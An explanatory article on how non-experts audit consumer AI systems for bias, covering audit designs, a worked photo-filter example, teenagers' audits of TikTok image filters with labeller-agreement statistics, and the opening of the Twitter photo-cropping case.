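# How people without technical training can audit consumer AI systems, and what their findings can support

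## What an end-user audit is and how one is carried out

In an algorithm audit, someone examines a software system from the outside by giving it many inputs, recording the outputs, and drawing conclusions about how it behaves. In an end-user audit, ordinary users do some or all of that work. The systems are consumer products that run on AI or other automated rules, such as face filters, recommendation feeds, chatbots, and shopping apps that set prices by software. Companies rarely publish how these products work and often change them without notice, so an outsider usually has only the inputs and outputs to go on.

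*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output in order to draw conclusions about its "opaque inner workings and possible external impact". Later researchers mostly borrow this definition. Repetition matters because it can show whether a result is part of a pattern. An earlier paper, also titled *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), points out that YouTube might recommend one odd video to one person for any number of reasons, and that the recommendation becomes a problem if it belongs to a widespread pattern. Drawing conclusions about the inner workings is the ambitious part of an audit, since an outsider sees only the algorithm's behaviour and has to infer the rest.

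Social scientists used audits long before anyone applied them to software. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed them to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under Black-sounding ones. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, applied the idea to Google. In 2012 she searched for her own name and saw an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?", though she had no arrest record. She then collected the ads that Google showed for more than 2,000 real people's names and found that ads for typically Black names were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record.

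Most people who encounter a result like Sweeney's don't audit the system. *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists their usual options as getting angry and doing nothing, leaving the platform, or reporting the incident and hoping for a fix. People who report an incident want the company to fix their own case. Product reviewers judge whether a product suited them, and nobody expects a second reviewer to agree. An auditor makes a claim about the system and gives enough detail for a stranger to run the same inputs and check it.

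Metaxa and colleagues distinguish audits from two similar kinds of testing that developers do on their own products. In an A/B test, a company studies its users by showing two versions of a page to two groups and measuring how they respond. In a test suite, a programmer checks a list of cases, each of which passes or fails. An auditor studies the system rather than its users, and the finding emerges only from the aggregate results. Auditors also work without inside knowledge, often without the company's consent, and sometimes without the company noticing.

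The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and notes that a law may use "audit" for a self-assessment or for a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. A company may therefore announce a successful audit that involved no outside testing.

### How users take part

Some audits are unplanned. A user notices something odd during ordinary use, tries to make it happen again, and tells other people, who try it too. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named this practice and collected 15 cases, including one in which Twitter users tested how the site cropped photos. In a smaller case, Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every item expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the site calculated 2.5. They tried other combinations of marks and described the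 problem in their hotel reviews, because the site gave them no way to talk to one another. Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1.

The attention an everyday audit attracts is a poor guide to the quality of its evidence. The hotel guests plainly showed the effect but got little publicity. Small businesses got a great deal of publicity when they accused Yelp of hiding their good reviews unless they bought advertising. Almost 700 lawsuits accumulated over the years, but no one proved the accusation.

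It is also a poor guide to how many people tested anything. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) sorted 17,984 tweets from four such episodes by what each contributed. They labelled 1,800 by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. Depending on the case, between 0.14% and 5.69% of tweets offered a hypothesis. The share with evidence ranged from 3.65%, in a dispute over credit limits on the Apple Card, to 72.5% for Portrait AI, an app that repaints photos in the style of old European portraits. But many Portrait AI users were only sharing their pictures, so that figure overstates the amount of testing. In every case, the median participant posted once. Many of the other tweets expressed emotional reactions or passed on news, rather than testing anything. Li and colleagues think these tweets are what gets companies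 and regulators to respond, and they may well be right.

Other audits are more structured, but users still lead them. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more narrowly than the definition above, to mean an audit of a whole system led by people without technical training, using software that helps them form hypotheses, find evidence and communicate the result. The paper argues for this approach because experts test only the hypotheses they think of, while users see effects that no expert is around to see. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar tool for generative AI, which lets users compare outputs, reflect on one another's findings, and report and verify them.

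In some studies, users only supply data: researchers choose the question and the inputs, volunteers or paid workers run a search or provide a screenshot, and the researchers analyze the results. Shen and colleagues distinguish these studies from everyday auditing because participants often do not know the audit's direction and have no say in it. Such studies are still end-user audits in the broad sense, since users carry out one of the steps, but they do not show whether untrained people can design a test or interpret its results.

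Guiding users through an audit can limit what they find. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe a spectrum from audits that practitioners direct to audits that users direct. They talked to 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had tried to involve users. The practitioners wanted users to catch what their own teams had missed, but found it hard to steer users towards productive tests without steering them into the team's own blind spots.

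Sandvig and colleagues had earlier sorted audits by a different question, namely how the auditor gets at the system. They describe five designs:

- In a code audit, the auditor reads the program. Outsiders seldom get the chance, and it may not settle much: Reddit published part of its ranking code, and expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did.
- In a noninvasive user audit, the auditor asks users what they saw in normal use, or has them share it.
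- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and stores the replies.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users, typically through accounts the researchers have created for the purpose.
- In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, real people do the testing on the researchers' instructions, for pay or as volunteers.

An audit that collects volunteers' records of their ordinary use has a noninvasive design. Causes are hard to infer because nobody has varied anything, and the sample may lack the people the system treats badly. Screenshots or browser extensions are better than questionnaires because memory is unreliable. An audit in which volunteers run assigned searches, or act as what Sandvig and colleagues call "secret shoppers", has a collaborative design. A person who opens a few fresh accounts by hand and gives each one different habits is running a small sock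 puppet audit without the programming. Everyday auditing has no category of its own in the scheme because all five designs assume an organiser.

### The five steps, with an invented example

*Learning About Algorithm Auditing in Five Steps* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024) divides an audit into five steps: developing a hypothesis, choosing inputs, running the tests, analysing the data and reporting the results. Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues drew the steps from expert practice and used them in workshops where teenagers tested TikTok filters. Not every audit follows these steps, or follows them in order. As an example, suppose that a photo app has a filter called Dusk, and that two friends, Mara and Joel, suspect it of lightening skin. The app, the friends and all their results are invented.

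**Hypothesis.** Trained auditors often start from earlier research. The main expert example in Morales-Navarro and colleagues, a study of how Google's image search depicts people in different occupations, tested a hypothesis that followed up a 2015 audit. Experts also start from personal experience, as Sweeney did, and untrained users nearly always do. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched 23 ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in image search and found that personal experience of bias heavily guided where they looked. This is an advantage because it leads people to problems that a research team would not think of. However, newcomers in particular may begin from vague perceptions and speculation, according to *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024), and vague perceptions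 are hard to test.

Mara's first attempt is "Dusk is biased against dark skin." No result could count against this, because she has not said what the filter would have to do to count as biased. Her second attempt is "At strength 50, Dusk lightens dark skin more often than it lightens light skin." This would be wrong if the filter lightened nobody's skin, or if it lightened everyone's equally often.

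An expert picks inputs that could disprove the hypothesis. The image-search team chose 100 occupations, some with a balanced workforce and some with a documented imbalance, so that they could tell a skewed search engine from one that accurately reflected a skewed profession. Users tend to improvise, reacting to the last result or uploading whatever picture they have, often one of their own face. Li and colleagues noticed that improvised inputs make results harder to compare than when everyone tests the same few pictures.

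Mara and Joel need a pair of controlled inputs, which differ only in the feature under test. They take one portrait of Mara, who has light skin, and call it photo A. Photo B is a copy in which they have darkened only the skin, using an editor. If they instead compared a photo of Mara by a window with one of Joel under a lamp, the light would differ along with the skin, and either could explain the result. The light would then be a confounder. The edited pair is well controlled but somewhat artificial, since a filter might treat edited skin differently from real skin. They would also want unedited photographs of real people, and would have to accept looser control in those.

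**Tests.** Experts run every input they planned and save every output, often with a script. The image-search team collected the top 100 images for each of its 100 occupations that way. A script is not essential. Sweeney did 1,373 of her searches by hand and automated only 812, although Sandvig and colleagues doubted that people testing by hand would gather enough data to be useful.

Users mostly test on impulse or repeat a test that someone else has posted, and they keep at most a screenshot. Even a well-organised collection of user reports can leave out what a second tester would need. DeVos and colleagues had participants keep a two-week diary of suspicious behaviour, with a screenshot, a short description, how they had found the case, and why and to whom it might be harmful. The diary produced 160 reports covering a wide range of possible biases, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate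 searching. These reports are useful for deciding what to examine more closely, but the diary had no fields for the software version, settings or number of attempts.

A log supplies these. Each row holds an input-output pair, the circumstances in which the app produced it, and one person's judgement of it. Here is the start of Mara and Joel's, with the label recording how the skin in the output compares with the skin in the input:

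| Date | App version | Settings | Input | Output | Run number | Label | Labelled by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March | 4.1 | Dusk on, strength 50 | Photo A | A-1.png | 1 | same | Mara |
| 3 March | 4.1 | Dusk on, strength 50 | Photo B | B-1.png | 1 | lighter | Mara |
| 3 March | 4.1 | Dusk on, strength 50 | Photo B | B-2.png | 2 | lighter | Mara |
| 3 March | 4.1 | Dusk on, strength 50 | Photo B | B-2.png | 2 | same | Joel |
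| 3 March | 4.1 | Dusk off | Photo B | B-off.png | 1 | same | Mara |
| 10 March | 4.2 | Dusk on, strength 50 | Photo B | B-3.png | 3 | same | Mara |

The log includes the run number because many AI systems give different outputs for the same input, and only repeat runs show by how much. The row with Dusk off is a control. If photo B had come out lighter there too, the app's ordinary picture processing would be the likelier cause. In the last row, the filter may have changed with the update, or its output may simply vary from run to run. A single run on version 4.2 can't show which, but without the version column, readers wouldn't know that the update was a possible cause.

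**Analysis.** The image-search team paid crowdworkers to label the apparent gender and race of the people in the pictures, then compared the totals with official US employment figures. The pictures overrepresented men and, to a greater degree, white people. Expert analysis can also be simpler. Sweeney calculated percentages, which can be done by hand or in a spreadsheet, though some claims need further statistics to rule out chance. Users are more likely to interpret individual outputs using their own experience, or to check whether they get the same result as someone else.

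Mara and Joel gave the same output, B-2.png, different labels. By Mara's label, photo B came out lighter in both runs on 3 March, and by Joel's it did so in only one. They could agree on a stricter rule, such as reading the brightness of the same spot on the cheek with an image editor's colour picker, and then relabel every output by that rule, including the ones they already agree about. It would also help if the person labelling did not know the hypothesis, since Mara expects to see lighter skin and may see it for that reason. They also have to count every run, including the 10 March row, even though it does not fit the pattern.

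**Report.** Experts publish papers, work with journalists, build websites where people can explore the data, or take the finding to the team that makes the product. Users post their findings online. A post can reach far more people than a paper does, but it tends to present the most striking output and a conclusion, and leave out the uneventful runs. In collective audits, users' separate findings may also never be combined. In all the cases they examined closely, Shen and colleagues saw that users lacked effective ways to keep track of one another's findings, and they suggest that one of the users should take on the job of synthesising them. Reporting is a small job for Mara and Joel, who would publish the hypothesis, both photos, the labelling rule and the whole log.

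### Four kinds of claim

If the log grows to several hundred rows, Mara and Joel might want to make any of four claims about Dusk, and they could easily shift from one to another without noticing.

An existence claim is a claim that a behaviour occurred at least once under stated conditions. An example is "Dusk lightened photo B on 3 March, in version 4.1, at strength 50."

A frequency claim is a claim that the behaviour occurs in a given share of a defined set of uses, such as "Dusk lightens the skin in three out of ten portraits that students at our school took this term." The set is part of the claim, because "Dusk lightens skin 30% of the time" has no clear meaning without it.

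A difference claim is a claim that outputs differ between two groups or two kinds of input. Mara's testable hypothesis is one, because it compares dark skin with light.

A causal claim is a claim that a particular feature of the input, or a rule inside the system, produced the difference. "Dusk treats these photos differently because of skin tone" is a causal claim about the input. "Dusk pulls every face towards one target brightness" is a causal claim about the system.

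The kind of claim an auditor needs depends on the complaint. Shen and colleagues distinguish instance-based from comparison-based auditing. When Google Photos labelled a user's Black friends as "gorillas", one instance was enough to demand a remedy, and nobody had to show how often it happened or whether white people got the label less. But one arrest ad beside one name could have been an accident, so Sweeney had to compare many names to make a difference claim.

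She did not draw a conclusion about the cause. Metaxa and colleagues explain that advertisers may have deliberately aimed the arrest ads at Black-sounding names. Or advertisers may have given Google several versions of an ad, and Google's software may have favoured whichever drew more clicks. That could produce the same pattern if people who searched for Black-sounding names clicked more often on the version about arrests. Someone looking only at the ads could not tell which explanation was right.

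## Teenagers test TikTok's image filters

In the summer of 2024, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania spent two weeks at a science centre in the northeastern United States with 14 teenagers, aged 14 and 15, who audited TikTok's image filters. These filters use generative AI to redraw a user's picture of a face in a new style or role. People make them in Effect House, a TikTok program, by typing a text prompt such as "basketball player". Effect House also previews a filter on any photograph, which makes it convenient for testing.

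The researchers had already run two shorter workshops. In autumn 2023 they asked older students to find moments when filters went wrong, and some students drew hasty conclusions. In spring 2024 they taught the five steps, but participants tested only about five pictures. For the summer workshop, the researchers set a minimum of 30 pictures. The teenagers' names below are pseudonyms.

### A classmates' filter and 33 faces

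In the first week the teenagers built filters and audited one another's. The five-step paper by Morales-Navarro and colleagues follows one pair, Ishmael and Ziyi, who audited a filter their classmates had designed to give people red hair and red clothes and place them in front of a cloudy sky. Ziyi tried it on Effect House's sample faces and noticed within minutes that it turned everyone into a woman. Ishmael tried it on himself, and it showed him as a light-skinned woman with red nails and blush. They hypothesized that the filter always makes people look female, which is a good hypothesis because a single man who still looked male would refute it.

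To help the pair choose inputs, the researchers gave them a blank chart with two axes. The pair used one axis for gender and made room for non-binary people after a question from one of the centre's educators. Ziyi suggested hair length for the other, since people read long hair as female. The grid below has the same axes, and its entries are an interpretation of what a female-looking output would mean in each position.

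| | Male | Non-binary or in between | Female |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short hair | The filter changed the person's gender | The filter pushed the face towards female | No change of gender to see |
| Long hair | The filter changed the person's gender, perhaps in response to the hair | The filter pushed the face towards female, perhaps in response to the hair | No change of gender to see |

Without the chart, the teenagers might easily have collected images of short-haired men and long-haired women, making hair length a confounder. They also varied skin tone, though the chart had no axis for it and their hypothesis did not mention race.

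They collected 33 pictures and ran the filter on each. Every output looked female. They also recorded that every output had blush, tanned skin and "eurocentric features", and that only 75% had the red hair the filter was supposed to give.

Some of the pair's arithmetic is off. They reported that their inputs were 60% male, 30% female and 30% non-binary, which adds up to 120%. Twenty men, ten women and three non-binary people would make 33, so the last figure may be a slip for 10%, but that is a guess. They also reported that 26% of hairstyles changed, but no whole number of pictures out of 33 comes to 26%. The main finding, that every output looked female, still holds as long as plenty of the people did not look female in the original pictures, because it does not depend on the exact mix. The error would have mattered a great deal if the pair had claimed that the filter changed men more often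 than non-binary people.

Morales-Navarro and colleagues chose this pair for the paper as the most promising example, so the case shows what teenagers of this age can do with help but is little evidence of what they typically do. The pair also could not tell whether their classmates' prompt or TikTok's model caused the fault, because the filter combines the two. In the second week, the whole group tested the model itself.

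### The model behind the filters

*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes this larger audit. In the first week, the small groups had run about 30 tests each, too few to support strong conclusions, so the researchers had all 14 teenagers build one data set together.

The teenagers began with an hour of free exploration. Twyla put in a picture of a dog and got a cat. Ziyi found that the model did nothing to upside-down faces. Kayden and Ishmael tried two prompts on the same photograph of a Black woman, and got a tanned white woman for "tennis player" and a Black man for "basketball player". This result persuaded the group to study jobs. The lead facilitator then combined several of the teenagers' ideas into one hypothesis: "Effect House's image model reinforces gender and race stereotypes about different occupations."

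That hypothesis is harder to refute than Ishmael and Ziyi's because it does not specify which stereotype goes with which job, or how strongly the pictures must lean toward a stereotype to count as evidence. For example, more of the judges looked female than male, which runs against the usual stereotype, but the hypothesis is worded too loosely for this result to count against it.

The teenagers drew the jobs from their own lives and from stereotypes they knew. Ishmael proposed "rapper" because it made him think of Black men. The list also included "nail technician", the job of Ziyi's mother. Morales-Navarro and colleagues know of no expert audit that had used either. Twyla pointed out that chefs and cooks do the same work, but people picture chefs as men and cooks as women. "Chef" and "cook" would have made a good controlled pair, but only "chef" reached the final list. Some groups tried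 out jobs in Effect House while they were still choosing. This is a natural way to get ideas, but it favours jobs that have already produced dramatic results.

The group ended up with 25 occupations, loosely defined to include "scammer" and "Harvard student". They wrote four prompts for each, describing the person at work, tired, happy or with friends, and ran every prompt on 12 faces. That makes 25 × 4 × 12 = 1,200 tests, with 48 pictures for each occupation and 100 for each face. They kept the settings fixed throughout, leaving the prompt strength slider, which runs from 0 to 1 and controls how heavily the model restyles the face, at its default of 0.5. The testing took two and a half hours, at about 86 tests per person.

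The teenagers did most of the work, but the researchers made several of the decisions that held it together:

| Step | Teenagers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | Explored the tool and noticed the patterns | Wrote the final wording |
| Inputs | Chose the occupations and brainstormed the prompts | Asked for a list of occupations and supplied the face images |
| Tests | Ran the tests and saved the outputs | Built the shared spreadsheet |
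| Analysis | Decided what to label and labelled 13 occupations | Suggested making tables and counting changes; later labelled all the pictures themselves |
| Report | Chose audiences and made videos and slides | Showed examples of earlier reports |

Morales-Navarro and colleagues call the teenagers the main decision-makers from beginning to end. That is fair for the occupations and the analysis, but it slightly overstates the teenagers' role in the rest. Without shared faces and a shared spreadsheet, the group would probably have produced several small collections that nobody could combine.

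### The teenagers' figures and the researchers' figures

For the analysis, the teenagers split into small groups, and each group labelled whatever it found interesting. After the workshop, three of the researchers labelled all 1,200 pictures to see whether they reached the same conclusions as the teenagers.

| Occupation | Teenagers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carpenter | 91.7% men | 94% male-looking |
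| Fast food worker | 80% female-looking | 75% female-looking |
| Rapper, gender | 96% more masculine | 96% male-looking |
| Nail technician | 87% more feminine (one participant); 83% with makeup (another group) | 75% female-looking |
| Priest | 100% men | 83% male-looking |
| Rapper, skin or race | 100% with darker skin | 60% of a different race from the input |

The two figures for carpenters, 91.7% and 94%, differ by only one picture out of 48 (44 versus 45). Some of the other matches are partly luck. The teenagers' 80% for fast food workers comes from the "at work" prompt alone, which gave 12 pictures, while the researchers' 75% covers all four prompts. Ibrahim's 96% for rappers appears in his group's findings as "looked more masculine", which compares the output with the input. The researchers recorded only how the output looked, so they would count a man who came out unchanged as male-looking,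 even though he looked no more masculine than before.

The counts differ most clearly for priests, by about eight pictures out of 48. Ishmael and Brooklyn Mae labeled every face male or female, while the researchers also had a label for ambiguous faces. This may explain part of the gap. Morales-Navarro and colleagues conclude that some of the exact numbers differed but the trends had the same direction. The direction does match for every gender figure in the table, though this is a fairly weak test of agreement because there are only two possible directions.

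The comparison is also limited because both sets of labels describe the same pictures, and the researchers chose their categories after seeing what the teenagers had looked at. It is good evidence that the teenagers read the pictures much as experienced auditors did, but it cannot show whether Effect House would generate similar pictures again.

The researchers' complete count is more informative about the model. The input faces were half male and half female, but 55% of the outputs looked male, 41% looked female, and the rest were ambiguous. Male-looking faces were the larger group in 19 of the 25 occupations, but that proportion depends heavily on which jobs the teenagers listed, and a few more like receptionist would have lowered it. The contrast between particular jobs is more reliable. Among receptionists 83% looked female, and among rappers 96% looked male. This supports a difference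 claim, and it's also good evidence that the job word caused the difference, because both sets of pictures started from the same 12 faces at the same settings. More pictures would not explain why the model associates the word with one gender.

A filter starts from a particular person's face, and a woman who tries a carpenter filter presumably wants to see herself as a carpenter. Accurately reflecting the fact that most carpenters are men would be a reasonable defence of an image search engine, but it doesn't work as well for a filter.

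Race changed less often than gender. The researchers saw it change in 13% of pictures overall. The rate was highest for rappers, at 60%, followed by carpenters and senators at 19% each. The rate for "basketball player" was therefore at most 19%, although Kayden had reported on the first day that the prompt turned the skin Black whatever face he gave it. He may have used other settings in his early trials, or tried too few faces. In any case, the observation that started the audit was not typical of how the model behaved in the full set of tests. The teenagers may never have learned this, because basketball players were not among the occupations they analysed.

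Five of the six groups of teenagers reported on age, although nobody had asked them about it and the hypothesis did not mention it. They noticed that the filter made people look older as presidents and senators, and younger as fast food workers and STEM students. The researchers knew of no other audit of image bias that had studied age. They added it to their own labels and found that apparent age changed in 46.75% of all pictures, mainly because the model had added wrinkles. The change was most common for priests and presidents, at 83.3% each. Because the idea came from these same pictures, a careful auditor would confirm it on new faces. Still, the effect is large, and expert auditors working from the usual categories of race and gender could well have missed it.

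### How often labellers agree

All these figures depend on people labelling pictures by eye, which the researchers themselves found difficult. Three of them first labelled 20 pictures together and discussed their reasons. Then each labelled the same 240 pictures alone. For most categories, they agreed on between 76% and 92% of pictures. But they agreed on only 50.42% when judging whether the skin had become lighter, become darker or stayed the same, and on 50.83% when judging whether the person looked more masculine, more feminine or the same.

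They replaced both categories with two simpler questions, whether the person appeared to change race and whether the person appeared to change gender. When they labelled the 240 pictures again, they agreed on 82.50% of them for race and 81.25% for gender. The average kappa across their categories was 0.65.

Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, which a plain percentage does not. Suppose that two people check 100 pictures for grey hair, and that each marks 10 pictures as having it. If they had marked those pictures at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, nearly all of them pictures that both left unmarked (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The formula is:

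κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 94 pictures, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. The researchers used Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two labellers. It takes the share of pairs of labellers who agree on each picture and averages this over all the pictures. It calculates chance agreement from how often the labellers as a group used each label.

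An average kappa of 0.65 therefore means that the three researchers got about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They call this substantial, the usual term for values between 0.61 and 0.80, though the cut-offs are only a convention. An average can also hide low agreement on one category, and changes of race are a likely candidate because they were uncommon. If two people each marked a random 13% of pictures as showing a change, they would agree on about 77% of pictures, and three people would all agree on about 66%, so 82.50% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

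The replacement also changed what the audit could detect. A filter can noticeably lighten someone's skin without making them look like a member of another race. The researchers' 13% does not include such cases, although "whitewashing" by a scuba-diving filter was one of Ishmael and Kayden's first complaints. Nothing in the researchers' figures really corresponds to Ibrahim's claim that every rapper came out with darker skin, so nobody has checked it.

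Skin tone is hard to label even with much better preparation. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes a data set whose annotators followed a 10-page protocol and placed people on a 10-step scale. On the pictures used to check agreement, they chose the same step only 38.8% of the time, though 88% of their answers were within one step of each other. Professionals don't always judge the same thing, either. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers tended to assess the skin as it appeared in the image, while some dermatologists tried to estimate the tone of skin not exposed to the sun. An auditor who needs to detect slight lightening would do better to measure the colour of a fixed spot on the cheek, as Mara and Joel could have done. However, a filter that also changes the lighting would make that measurement unreliable too.

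### Overall impressions and visible markers

Some of the teenagers noticed the labelling problem before the researchers did. Ibrahim and others recorded their overall impression of each face, such as more feminine or older. Selena objected that "what 'older' means is kind of subjective", and Ziyi proposed that their group look for wrinkles and grey hair instead. For rappers, she suggested counting faces with facial hair rather than deciding which faces were men. The group also used makeup as a sign of femininity and smooth skin as a sign of youth.

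The researchers' results partly support Ziyi's approach. They agreed far more often on visible markers, such as wrinkles and facial hair, than on skin complexion or exaggerated gender. But they also agreed fairly well on whether a person had changed gender, even though that is an overall impression too. The two categories that failed both required judging degree, so a plain yes-or-no question may help people agree as much as a visible marker does.

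A marker can be easy to see and still be a poor measure of what the auditor cares about. The researchers counted smile lines as wrinkles, and one of the four prompts asked for a happy person, so they may have recorded some faces as older only because they were smiling. News anchors had wrinkles in 95.8% of outputs, and it would be useful to know how many of them were smiling.

The results also depend on whether the auditor counts a marker in the output or a change from the input. Ibrahim judged that 56% of taxi drivers looked older than the original face. The researchers found wrinkles on 93.7% of taxi drivers, but some of the original faces already had wrinkles. Counting only changes can instead understate the effect. Kayden and Dalia wrote that the model made all the STEM students look younger, whereas the researchers found that it removed wrinkles from only 16.67% of them. Both could be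 right, since a smooth face can be made to look younger without losing any wrinkles.

The best way to check whether a visible feature matches an overall impression is to label the same pictures for both. The teenagers happened to do this for rappers. One group found facial hair on 95% of the outputs, and Ibrahim, working from his impression, labeled 96% as more masculine. Facial hair was evidently a good marker for that occupation. It would be useless for nail technicians, because their faces became more feminine and most had no beard to begin with.

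### What the 1,200 tests leave open

The teenagers' 1,200 tests covered each combination of 25 occupations, 4 prompts and 12 faces only once. Random variation between runs matters less in an occupation's total, which covers 48 pictures, than in the single before-and-after pairs that people share in videos. According to Evelyn Yu's 2024 poster *Developing the Five Steps of Algorithm Auditing for K-12 Artificial Intelligence Education*, two of the teenagers ran the tennis prompt twice when they first tried it. Repeating even one row of the final spreadsheet would have shown how much the results varied between runs, and therefore how far to trust the other rows.

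The group also didn't run a neutral prompt, such as "a person", on the same 12 faces, which would have shown what the model does to a face when no job is mentioned. It might, for example, add wrinkles to nearly everyone in that style. Comparing occupations partly solves this, because a general tendency would affect them all, but it can't show how much of the ageing in any one occupation came from the job word.

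The teenagers analysed 13 of the 25 occupations. Ziyi explained that she and Kalem had picked the occupations with "the most physical change" between input and output. This makes for a better video, but it would give viewers an exaggerated idea of how the model usually behaves. The researchers' labels don't have this problem because they cover all 25 occupations.

Horacio found another limit on his own when, while labelling, he reran some of the tests with the prompt strength at 1.0. Some prompts that had shown no change of gender at 0.5 showed an obvious one at 1.0. This is unsurprising, since the slider is meant to exaggerate the effect, but it means that every percentage in the audit applies only to a strength of 0.5. A filter maker who turns the slider up may get a much more stereotyped filter. Horacio was right to change only one setting, but without repeat runs at 0.5 he could not rule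 out ordinary variation between runs.

The choice of faces also affected the results. Two of the 12, the actor Jason Momoa and a bearded man from Effect House's own samples, looked male in all 100 of their outputs. Another 12 faces could have given noticeably different percentages. The 48 pictures of each occupation are also not fully independent, because they reuse the same faces, and this affects the margin of error. Several of the faces were celebrities, and the model may have drawn them differently from people who were not in its training data.

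### What young testers notice and miss

Without guidance, teenagers test quickly and broadly. In *Rapid Testing, Duck Lips, and Tilted Cameras*, Vogelstein, Konda and colleagues analysed screen recordings from the autumn 2023 workshop, in which seven high school students explored TikTok filters for 31 minutes. Together the students tried 189 filters. They changed the camera's angle or framing 271 times, and pouted, raised their eyebrows or tilted their heads 213 times. They also pointed their phones at friends, drawings and photographs.

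Some of the students' testing was somewhat systematic. One student, Nakira, repeated the same pout and head tilt across many filters, which gave her a rough controlled input. Another, Danica, tried 27 filters in under four minutes, then spent more than ten minutes on a single one, often in a fixed pose. On a filter that added facial hair, she arranged her own hair over her face to see what would happen. But Vogelstein and colleagues note that the students kept adjusting their inputs in response to what they saw, which works better for finding a hypothesis than for testing one. The study measures how much the students experimented, and does not establish whether their conclusions about the filters were correct.

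The teenagers' familiarity with phone cameras helped them judge other people's audits. In July 2024, three of the seven advised six high school computer science teachers who had just audited TikTok filters. Noh, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Youth as Advisors in Participatory Design*, report that Eric, one of the three, correctly worked out that some teachers had photographed another screen, and warned that the glare could affect the result. Two teachers had tested whether an anime filter removed glasses, using three men and three women, each with and without glasses. They reported that it removed glasses from 33% of the men and 100% of the women, which means one man and all three women. Nadine praised them for keeping the same people in both conditions, while Eric wanted them to test more people.

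The same teenagers who spot glare may read too much into one picture. During the 1,200 tests, the model gave the actress Lupita Nyong'o a neck tattoo under the "tattoo artist" prompt. According to Yu's poster, one student concluded that the tattoo represented the shackles of slavery because Nyong'o is Black. The other faces did not get neck tattoos, so the difference was worth following up, but a single output can't support that explanation. Another student had trouble with rotated faces and blamed the AI's training. She may have been right, but her tests could not confirm it.

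Lessons from adults also affect what young testers look for. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 teenagers to "break" an image generator, Google's image search and Google's search suggestions by getting an output that was wrong, objectionable or potentially harmful. At first their tests varied widely. One who crocheted saw that the stitches in a generated garment were impossible, and one who knew about sharks noticed the wrong species. Others tried slang that adults might not have known to test. The researchers then gave a 15-minute lesson on bias, with examples involving gender and race, and had the teenagers try again. The share of inputs about people's identities rose from 11.4% to 48.4%, while fact checks fell from 16.7% to 4.7%.

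Solyst and colleagues take the change as evidence that the teenagers had come to see AI's social harms, but warn that this kind of support may narrow what young people look for. Both points seem right, though without a comparison group, some of the change could have come from practice or from the shorter second session. If a lesson on bias makes teenagers test for bias and stop checking the sharks, an organiser who wants to find unfamiliar problems should let them explore first. The Pennsylvania researchers left time for exploration, but only after the teenagers had spent a week auditing.

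Solyst and colleagues agreed with all 32 log entries in which a teenager claimed to have broken the AI, and they saw harm in 19 of the 20 reports that the teenagers later wrote with a purpose-built tool. Most of these claims were only that a problem existed, though, so one good example was enough for each. The researchers also knew the teenagers' conclusions when they gave their own. Since they checked only problems that the teenagers had reported, the figures can't show how many the teenagers missed. Most of the 17 teenagers had some computing experience, so a typical school class might do less well.

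The Pennsylvania team has since helped to turn its workshops into lessons. *K-12 AI Auditing Lessons* (Butapetch, Fields and colleagues, 2025) sets out a high school course that takes about two weeks of class time. Stanford CRAFT's two-hour lesson, *How can I audit the algorithms behind everyday social media filters*, gives students a ready-made database of inputs and outputs from TikTok's AI Manga filter. This spares them the tedious testing and could leave time for several students to label the same pictures and compare answers. But a student who wonders, as Horacio did, what would happen at a different setting can't find out from the database alone.

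## Twitter users test automatic photo cropping

In September 2020, Twitter users began to suspect that the site's photo previews favoured lighter faces. They tested this without the facilitators, timetable and shared spreadsheet that the teenagers who audited TikTok's filters had. Their tests became one of the best-known cases of everyday auditing, and the case is unusually informative because Twitter later ran a much larger test of the same model and published the results.

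On Friday 18 September, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted about a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. He attached a wide screenshot of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland. He flipped the picture so that they swapped places, and the preview still showed only him. He tweeted about that too, and other users started testing their own pictures. On Monday 21 September, they posted more than 3,000 tweets about the cropping.

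### How the software picked the crop

Twitter had been cropping photo previews since 2018 with a model that predicts saliency, or how strongly each part of a picture draws the eye. Developers train these models on recordings of where people, often college students, look first, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

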